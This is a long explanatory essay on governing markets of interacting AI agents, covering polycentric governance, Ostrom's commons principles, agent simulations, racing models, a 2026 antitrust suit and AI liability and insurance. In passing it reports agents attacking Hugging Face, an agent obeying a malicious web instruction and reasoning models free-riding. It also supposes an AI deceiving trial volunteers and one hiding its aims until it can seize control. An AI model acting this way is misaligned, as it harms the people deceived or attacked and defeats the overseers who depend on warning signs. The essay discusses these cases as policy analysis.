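Suppose the ten firms set up a market that charges 9 for dropping safety checks. A firm could gain 3 by trading elsewhere to avoid the charge, so it stays only if membership is worth more than that, perhaps because members can trade with each other safely. If each other member adds 0.5 to the value of membership, it is worth 4.5 when all ten belong, and nobody leaves. But if four firms leave for any reason, membership is worth only 2.5 to the remaining six, and they leave too. Such a market is also hard to start, because membership is worth more than 3 only once there are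 at least eight members.

A government could make leaving the market less attractive by refusing to enforce contracts made outside it. This would matter less to agents that exchange work for payment instantly, because they have little need for a court.

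## Can many overlapping authorities govern a market that no one controls?

Someone has to enforce charges, deposits and fines, but a single enforcer of every agent market would hold dangerous powers. Polycentric governance avoids this by dividing power among several overlapping authorities, none of which has final control over the whole system.

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom introduced the idea in 1961 with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Reformers wanted to merge the many small governments in and around American cities into a few large ones. The three replied that different public services work best at different scales. A neighbourhood can run its own playground, but cleaning up a river takes an authority that covers all of it.

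*Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016) describes authorities with overlapping responsibilities that continually adjust to one another and make new agreements, ideally producing an order that nobody directs. McGinnis treats a market as a simplified case in which people interact only by trading. A fuller system also has courts, regulators and associations, which can address harms that trade doesn't account for.

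### A pasture that lasted and a fishery that didn't

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets all the benefit of adding a cow but bears only a fraction of the damage. He concluded that only private ownership or outside force could save the pasture. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that Hardin was describing land that anyone could use without any rules. Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent Ostrom, studied shared land and water around the world and found that many communities had made their own rules. She won a Nobel prize for this work in 2009.

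One of her examples of rules that lasted comes from Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. In 1517 the villagers ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Winter hay came mostly from a family's own land, so the rule limited every herd, and neighbours could check it by counting cows. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. The village was still enforcing the rule in the 1970s.

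The fishery at Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, did much worse. Fishers with small boats made a good living there until the 1970s, when the government encouraged people to build larger trawlers. Tourism then brought charter boats and part-time fishers. By the early 1980s, so many people were competing for the same fish that little profit was left. A local cooperative had tried to settle the dispute between the trawler operators and the small-boat fishers, but it failed and closed.

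### Eight principles, tested on AI markets

Ostrom identified eight principles that tended to distinguish lasting commons from failed ones. Garrido-Merchán applies them to data, models and computing power that communities pool. Competing AI firms share less tangible things, such as the public's trust, the security of software they all use and the time available to fix mistakes.

| Principle | How AI markets compare |
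|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Poor. A few firms develop the best models, but anyone can run an open-weight one. |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute | Possible. A bank's agents and a shop's agents can have different rules. |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Poor. Firms can negotiate, but people outside the market have to rely on governments. |
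| Monitors are users, or answer to them | Mixed. Anyone can see a price, but few people can see a skipped safety check. |
| Penalties start small and grow | Good within a platform, poor between platforms. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Good within some platforms, poor between them. |
| Governments let users organise | Uncertain, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. |
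| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Partial. Firms, platforms and states all make rules, but often don't coordinate them. |

The principles fit best inside one company. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats them as ways for a company to keep its AI agents working towards shared goals. The company knows which agents it runs, can read their records and can switch them off. Between companies, membership is a problem from the start. If the leading American developers agreed on a safety rule, the agreement would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro's Chinese developer or anyone who had downloaded the model.

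Rivals have a good reason to monitor each other, since each loses if another cheats. But checking a competitor's safety tests could reveal its trade secrets, so the firms would probably need an inspector they all trusted. Small penalties work in a village because most offences do little damage and the offender has to go on living there. The rising fines in *Institutional AI* were similar, but the program that imposed them had access to everything the firms made, and nobody has that much access to every AI developer.

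Users also have to notice harm while they can still reverse it. Villagers can see bare patches in a pasture and send fewer cows the next summer. On Canada's Atlantic coast, trawlers kept finding the remaining shoals of northern cod, so catches stayed high as the stock shrank. Scientists overestimated how many fish were left, and the stock had collapsed by the time the government closed the fishery in 1992. An AI market could be similarly misleading. If every bank used the same flawed model, payments might work perfectly until they all stopped.

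### How overlapping authorities go wrong

McGinnis lists six ways polycentric systems commonly fail. They favour groups that organise easily, change only in small steps, become too complicated to understand, leave gaps between policy areas, coordinate badly and lack a clear shared purpose.

McGinnis warns that groups can use their ability to cooperate to exploit others, so he wants the people harmed by one group's cooperation to have the same opportunity to organise. This could matter a great deal for AI, because small groups with similar interests find it easier to organise than large, scattered ones. Four AI companies can arrange a meeting in an afternoon, while millions of people who each lose a little may never act together.

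Early successes can make later reform harder. Many supporters of Medicare, the American health programme for older people, hoped it would grow to cover everyone, but its cost created strong opposition to expanding it. A voluntary rulebook for AI agents could similarly satisfy the biggest firms and leave little support for a law that protected everyone else.

Elizabeth Baldwin, Andreas Thiel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers know too little about how polycentric systems change over the long term. This gap is serious if AI markets change within months.

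Overlapping authorities also let people leave one for another, which defenders of polycentric governance usually count as a strength. A family that dislikes its town's schools can move, and the town has a reason to improve them. But this works well only when the people who leave also bear most of the consequences of their choice. A company whose AI harms outsiders can move to a country with weak rules while the outsiders still bear the harm.

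The hardest case is one in which a single defector can harm everyone. Suppose ten developers agree not to release a dangerous kind of system, and each has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year. The chance that at least one breaks it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With a hundred developers, it is over 99%. Törbel could survive one extra cow and fine the owner afterwards, but a small first penalty is useless if the first offence is a catastrophe.

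Overlap can still help if each authority can stop a release. If three authorities each have an independent 50% chance of spotting the danger, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. But if a developer needs permission from only one of three countries, the most lenient country decides for everyone. For dangers of this kind, it makes more sense to rely on a few powerful states, as Shulman did, than on customs that develop slowly among many small groups.

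### Can AI agents look after a shared lake?

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents can govern a commons themselves. Five agents fished in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose how much to catch, then saw everyone's catch and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, so the agents could take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fishery collapsed.

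The researchers also tested a shared pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic. Of 15 language models, GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for 12 months in only 53% of runs. Most models never managed it. Agents that could talk overused the resource 21% less, and they did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already had time to cooperate, the survival rate fell to 33%.

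These are old models, and many of the failures came from not foreseeing the consequences of overfishing. Later work suggests that better reasoning may not be enough to prevent such failures. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, leaving others to contribute.

Larger groups can also do much worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for three games, some for selfish users and some for users who cared about the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. The table gives final welfare, from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

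| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a natural resource | 91% | 15% |

Part of this gap comes from the rules. In the public-good game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group, so someone who contributes £1 gets back 50p in a group of four but only about 3p in a group of 64. The agents were also anonymous and couldn't communicate, so they couldn't follow most of Ostrom's principles. The result is a warning about what happens in a large market without institutions, but it provides little evidence about whether institutions would work.

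In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own laws. Five agents again shared a lake, but now each had to catch 7 units a round or draw on its savings, and an agent that ran out starved. The agents could propose laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. An approved law took effect automatically and could limit catches, move money or expel a member.

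When the lake had plenty of fish, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. Rehm ran each version 40 times.

| Rules for the shrinking lake | Groups that lasted with nobody starving |
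|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with 100 units in a shared treasury | 27.5% |

With extended reasoning, all 11 successful groups expelled someone, which the measure doesn't count as starving. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Most groups with a treasury still failed, even though the shortfall was 7 units a round and 100 units could have covered it for the whole game.

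The agents often drafted laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents the same law in two forms. They approved it 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come in a later crisis. AI companies might also find it easier to agree on penalties before anyone knows which of them will be penalized.

The rules of a market can matter as much as the agents in it. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same models trade under five sets of rules. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central system collected and matched all the bids, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. Some jobs therefore suit a single central body. Polycentric governance can include such a body as long as it doesn't control everything else.

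### A race that makes caution expensive

AI companies could try to govern themselves by agreeing to slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled what might happen without an agreement.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

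Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that win is now less safe, which costs it *x*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ ÷ (n × e),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

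If every team's skill is public and *e* is 1, the leader can keep its safety level only as high as its lead in skill over the second team. If it went higher, the second team could overtake it by being reckless. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Teams | μ = 1, skills unknown | μ = 1, skills public | μ = 4, skills unknown | μ = 4, skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
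| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 60% | 65% |

The race here is more dangerous with more teams and safer when skill counts for more than recklessness. Reducing enmity (*e*) also lowers the risk. With five teams, μ at 1 and skills unknown, halving *e* cuts it from 80% to 60%.

The risk is also higher when the teams know how skilled everyone is. Ostrom's principles require monitoring, but publishing capability test results could make a race worse if the firms had no agreement to slow down. Monitoring to support an agreement would need to show each firm how careful its rivals were being, which capability tests don't measure.

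An agreement could make the teams much better off. With five teams, μ and *e* both at 1, and skills unknown, each team gets an average of 0.04 from the race, compared with 0.2 if all five chose full safety. But any one of them could then gain by cutting its safety, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement. The model also assumes that one winner determines the outcome for everyone, so it fits a single dangerous defector much better than a market in which many firms' systems do damage together.

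### Safety pact or cartel?

Leading AI companies moved towards such an agreement in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

On 18 September four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It also cites a statement that senior staff at several laboratories signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says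 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The staff described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, doesn't prohibit firms from independently making the same choice.

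Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and wrote that the government didn't need to join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

Altman's view is easier to defend for some kinds of cooperation than others. Companies that tell each other about a security flaw can still compete as hard as before, but an agreement to release models more slowly limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that antitrust law doesn't let rivals justify an agreement by claiming that competition is harmful. A pact to slow AI could face the same objection.

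Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue. Its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, though, so guidance might not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. An act of Congress could prevent such a suit, but President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

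Ostrom's seventh principle seems to support the companies, because users can't protect a shared resource if the government forbids them to organise. Fishers who agree to catch less also raise the price of fish, and a court that considered only this year's prices might call them a cartel. But McGinnis's warning about exploitation supports the subscribers, who are also using an institution to protect themselves from a group that can organise much more easily.

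Outsiders have reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning when he made the proposal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue for a different way to structure safety talks. A leading company's warning can be true even if it serves the company's interests, but that self-interest is a good reason for someone else to check the terms of its proposal.

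So far, the agreement also fails most of Ostrom's other tests. The public statements didn't create an inspector, a scale of penalties or a way to settle disputes, and they didn't cover developers in China. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best public models. If the leaders halved their pace and its developer didn't slow down, the developer would catch up in about six months, though it might take longer if it relies on copying the leaders' advances.

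In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Legislation could bind companies that would never join a pact, and it would give the public more say in the terms.

### Who should do what?

Proposals for governing interacting agents mostly divide the work between companies, shared platforms and public bodies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by how much authority the participants share. It identifies who could act on each risk but does not recommend policies.

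Companies that use the same marketplace need joint rules, because no single company controls all the agents. For example, a buyer might authorise an agent to spend $20,000, then cut the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. If the agent checked its limit only at the start, it could agree to pay too much. The buyer's company could make the agent check again before closing the deal, and the marketplace could give both sides time to cancel. The marketplace could also require each company to sign a record of what its agents did, so that investigators could trace a failure from one company to the next.

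No authority on the open internet can make everyone join it. Participants can adopt common standards and refuse to deal with agents that don't follow them, but they first need to know who owns those agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An owner with many agents could create a false reputation by having them vouch for each other, or outvote everyone else if each agent had a vote.

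Technical standards for agents' identities already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with the early web, where Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, made it easy for almost any website to get a security certificate. Nobody has the funding and authority to do the same for agents. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to try.

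The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution. It calls for standard agent identities, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring that can contain problems automatically, and incident reports before failures spread. It also proposes using liability, insurance and large buyers' standards to encourage good behaviour. Governments could also license private regulators as another layer.

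These measures would give the market some of the features of Ostrom's commons that it lacks, especially in membership and monitoring. It is less clear who would impose penalties across platforms or stop a failure spreading between them. One platform can shut down its own agents, but a wider halt would require competitors to act together within minutes. Reid and colleagues found no standards body that had brought the operators together to plan such a halt, and it is uncertain whether the law would protect an operator that triggered one. A government could settle this in advance by specifying who may order a halt, how long it may last, and who can overrule the order.

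## Can liability and insurance change what firms deploy?

Liability gives firms a reason to prevent emergencies in which someone would have to halt their AI agents within minutes, because people who are harmed can sue the firms for the cost. It resembles Pigou's charge on harm, except that a court sets the amount afterwards, based on the actual loss, so no regulator has to estimate it in advance.

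In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 3 by dropping its safety checks and costs the other nine firms 9 in total. If they win damages of 9 with probability *p*, the firm expects to pay 9*p*, which is more than its gain only when

p > 3 ÷ 9 = ⅓.

Injured parties therefore have to win more than one case in three, counting every harm that nobody notices or sues over as a loss.

### Negligence and strict liability

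Under negligence, an injured person must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement, so the firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

American courts often decide what care is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The checks cost 3 and prevent a loss of 9, so a firm that drops them is negligent. But once all ten firms have dropped their checks, each can say that it follows normal industry practice. Courts don't have to accept this defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugboats had them. It may still take courts years to decide what reasonable care means for AI agents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most claims for harm end in dismissal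 or settlement and so set no precedent.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence is also too narrow a test. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, it would probably consider whether an AI developer had run the usual tests, but not whether the developer should have released the model at all. Suppose a product earns its developer 5 and causes an expected harm of 9 even with every known check. Under negligence, the developer releases it and pays nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose 4 on average, so it keeps the product off the market. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they already do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

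### When a firm can't pay

Now suppose the harm is rare. Dropping the checks creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 9,000, so the expected harm is still 9. A firm with assets of 2,000 can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only 2. This is less than the 3 it gains by dropping the checks, so it drops them even if the injured are certain to win. Only a firm with assets of more than 3,000 would keep the checks.

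A party is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million. Because the company can never lose more than it owns, it might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

Shavell found that negligence can make a poor firm take more care than strict liability does. Suppose the checks only halve the danger, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Under strict liability, the firm with assets of 2,000 expects to pay 4 without the checks and 2 with them, so they aren't worth their cost of 3. Under negligence, a careful firm isn't liable, so it expects to pay 4 without the checks and nothing with them, and it keeps them. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite result in a model where precautions cost money instead of effort.

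Spreading AI over many firms makes the problem worse. One company with assets of 20,000 would keep its checks, but if it split into ten companies with 2,000 each, all ten would drop them. A large company can also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. Some of those start-ups are now much larger, but a small business running a downloaded model may have almost no assets. Some harms would also be too large for any company to pay for. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Friedman, 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*).

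A government could require firms to hold enough assets to pay for the worst accident they could cause. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can keep out firms whose work is worth doing. In Shavell's example, a firm would need 9,000 in assets to take a risk with an expected cost of 9. Such a rule would leave AI to the largest companies.

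### Which agent caused the harm?

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a payment network fails whenever six or more of ten firms drop their checks, and all ten do. Each firm can truthfully say that the network would have failed even if that firm had kept its checks. Courts sometimes make exceptions, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, but such exceptions are much harder to apply to thousands of agents that each contributed a little.

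Even a single agent's mistake can have several human causes. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) traces an AI system's output to people's decisions at five stages: choosing its objective, training it, deploying it, giving it a request and monitoring it afterwards. Hilbert thinks courts can usually divide responsibility by asking how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, but accepts that the law needs clearer rules for cases where many people build one system. Dividing responsibility becomes harder when one company's agent deals with another's. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent might also have followed a malicious instruction on a web page that has since disappeared.

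Joint and several liability lets victims collect the whole loss from any responsible party. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 9,000. A court finds the business that deployed it 80% at fault and the model's developer 20% at fault, but the business has only 1,000. If each is liable only for its own share, the developer pays 1,800, the business pays 1,000 and the victims are left 6,200 short. With joint and several liability, the developer pays 8,000 and the victims recover everything. The developer then has a good reason to be careful about who uses its model, though it may refuse to supply small businesses.

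*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used mock jurors to test whether jurors would find a rich company slightly at fault just so that someone could pay, and concluded that they were unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company. It proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI, and notes that Nevada already imposes such liability for toxic spills as an exception to its usual rule.

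Market-share liability applies when nobody can tell whose product did the harm. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California applied it to DES, a drug that had caused cancer in daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills decades earlier, so each manufacturer they sued could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. This was reasonable because the pills were essentially the same. AI models differ, and a careful developer would pay for a careless one's mistakes. If the ten firms have equal shares and one drops its checks, it pays only a tenth of the damage, or 0.9, and still gains overall.

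That changes if a firm can escape payment by proving that it kept its checks, because the careless firm then pays the full 9. Firms would need reliable records to prove this. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the log of an agent's interactions as the main evidence of where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. A duty to keep such logs would help under any of these rules, especially if courts held a missing log against the company that should have kept it. But a log of what an agent did may not be enough to establish what would have happened if it had acted differently.

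### The law in December 2026

The European Union will soon make some of this easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defects, so injured people have to prove a defect but not carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

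The directive covers injuries to people, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property and data. It wouldn't help the nine firms in the example, because they lost only profits. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

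The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, and courts have been adapting older rules. One court allowed a discrimination claim against Workday, a software company, to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. California's AB 316 has prevented defendants since January 2026 from arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). But a company can still blame the other companies whose agents were involved.

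On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state says that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and that it was one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may well be true, but a shared failing isn't necessarily a defence, as the tugboat owners found.

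PYMNTS reports that by June, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI, arguing that a developer is liable if it designs an AI system badly, leaves out safeguards or fails to warn users of its limits. According to Hilbert, people have also filed dozens of lawsuits that link psychotic breakdowns and suicides to AI systems. These cases mostly concern a single company's product and the people who used it. A harm that arises from interactions among many companies' agents would be much harder to bring to court.

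Some of the most feared outcomes of a distributed takeoff give nobody a legal claim. Workers usually can't sue over wages that AI has lowered, and customers can't sue over tacit collusion that competition law permits. Liability also doesn't easily cover the harm one developer causes by setting off a race. The Institute for Law & AI explains that if one laboratory publishes a discovery and its rivals rush out unsafe products to keep up, the victims can sue the rivals but not the first laboratory.

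### Paying for a near miss

California's suit concerns what OpenAI's agents might do in future as well as what they did in July. Weil proposes that ordinary damages also cover future risk, so that a company whose AI does some lesser harm would also pay for any risk of catastrophe that the harm reveals. His reason is that no one can sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the company responsible.

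Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Its developer would compensate those who fell ill. The developer would also pay punitive damages, because a system that would deceive people might have done something far worse.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages a victim should receive:

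S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A).

Here N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm for which people could collect damages. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure over all the harms counted in C_T.

Suppose that dropping the checks creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs 9,000 and leaves no working courts, and a 1-in-10 chance of an incident that costs a customer 10. If the firm owes only compensation, it expects to pay 1, so it drops the checks and gains 3. Under Weil's formula, N is 9, C_P is 10, C_T is 1 and the last ratio is 1, so the customer would receive an extra 90 in punitive damages after an incident. The firm now expects to pay 9 in punitive damages and 1 in compensation, so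 it keeps the checks. It could afford to pay the 90, but not the 9,000.

The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If the incident were also a 1-in-1,000 event, the punitive damages would have to be 9,000, and a firm with assets of 2,000 would again expect to pay only 2. Weil estimates that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to 10 times that loss if there are 10. An AI system that hid its aims until it could seize control might give no warning.

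Companies might also learn to prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model not to do anything embarrassing in front of customers. The last part of the formula is meant to discourage this by raising the award for injuries whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. In a reply to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted that the problem was real and said the ratio needed heavy weight for this reason.

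Juries would have to estimate the probability that a system causes human extinction, and experts disagree widely about it. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the punitive damages would be $80 billion. If the chance were one in ten million, they would be $8 billion. Weil suggests using tests of a model's abilities and behaviour to narrow the range, but no test yet measures the probability of extinction. With many interacting agents, a jury would also have to decide how much of the risk came from each company's system.

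There are legal obstacles too. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks courts could change this but legislatures are more likely to. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that the change might violate the constitutional right to due process and would affect every kind of injury claim. It also argues that such an indirect and unpredictable penalty may not make companies more careful. It proposes instead that the government insure the largest risks and charge companies according to how dangerous they are.

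A company would pay a government premium before any incident, which matters if takeoff is fast. Lawsuits take years, and a developer that expects to transform the economy within months might not worry much about a later verdict. Weil proposes passing a law in advance so that companies know what they would owe. That helps if companies expect the courts to keep working and to be able to collect.

### What an insurer can see

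Weil would also require developers to insure themselves for amounts that rise with their models' dangerous abilities. Judgment-proof firms rarely do this voluntarily, because most of the premium would protect other people. Full cover for the 1-in-1,000 loss of 9,000 would cost at least 9 a year, while an uninsured firm with assets of 2,000 expects to pay only 2.

If the law requires the firm to buy insurance, the effect depends on whether the insurer can verify the firm's checks. If it can, it charges 9 to a firm without checks and almost nothing to a firm with them, so the firm spends 3 on checks to save almost 9 on its premium. If it can't, it charges the same either way, and the firm drops its checks because its own 2,000 is no longer at risk. Shavell showed that in this second case, compulsory insurance can leave firms less careful than they would be with no insurance.

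Trout and colleagues, several of whom work in insurance, think insurers could learn a lot by testing agents, reading their logs and getting usage data from the companies that supply the models. They cite a survey of German businesses in which losses from cyberattacks rose over four years by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer, but careful firms may also have been more likely to buy insurance.

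AI changes faster than most things insurers cover. The length of the tasks that agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. A more serious obstacle for insurers is that many firms use the same models. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues, so a flaw in one model could cause losses at many firms at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 9,000 in a year, and charges each firm 9 a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer collects 9,000 a year and pays out 9,000 in an average year. If all the losses come from a flaw in one model, it pays nothing in most years, then owes 9 million in a single year, which is a thousand years of premiums.

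Insurers have started to exclude AI. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has let them exclude generative AI from general business liability cover, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have submitted. Specialist policies do cover AI, but only up to about $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 55 security threats with 26 insurance products and found that different insurers cover different types of AI risk. Some cover declines in a model's performance, for example, and others cover false statements by chatbots.

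Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, because such a failure could hit all their customers at once. The exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it leaves firms without cover for the kind of harm that many of them cause together. To enforce it, insurers would also need evidence that the failure came from the model itself and not from how a business had adapted it.

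A law requiring insurance that nobody sold would amount to a ban. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left some American vaccine makers and day-care centres unable to find insurance. Weil would accept a similar result for the most dangerous models, since a developer that couldn't persuade any insurer to cover its model probably shouldn't release it. The same rule could stop a lot of useful work if it applied to ordinary business agents.

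### How nuclear power solved part of the problem

Private insurers were also unwilling to cover the worst nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe the three-layer system that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to. Ordinary insurance pays roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident at an American nuclear plant. The owners of all the country's reactors then share the next $13 billion or so, whichever plant failed. Beyond that, the industry's liability ends, and any further help has to come from the government.

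The system has worked for the accidents so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the owners have never had to use the shared layer. But a much worse accident would cost more than the system could pay. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant would cost more than $100 billion.

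It is harder to say whether the system made reactors safer. The owners set up their own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping the industry police itself. But federal inspectors also regulated the plants, so insurance can't be the only reason for any improvement in safety. Weil argues that a cap on liability suits a system for compensating victims but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

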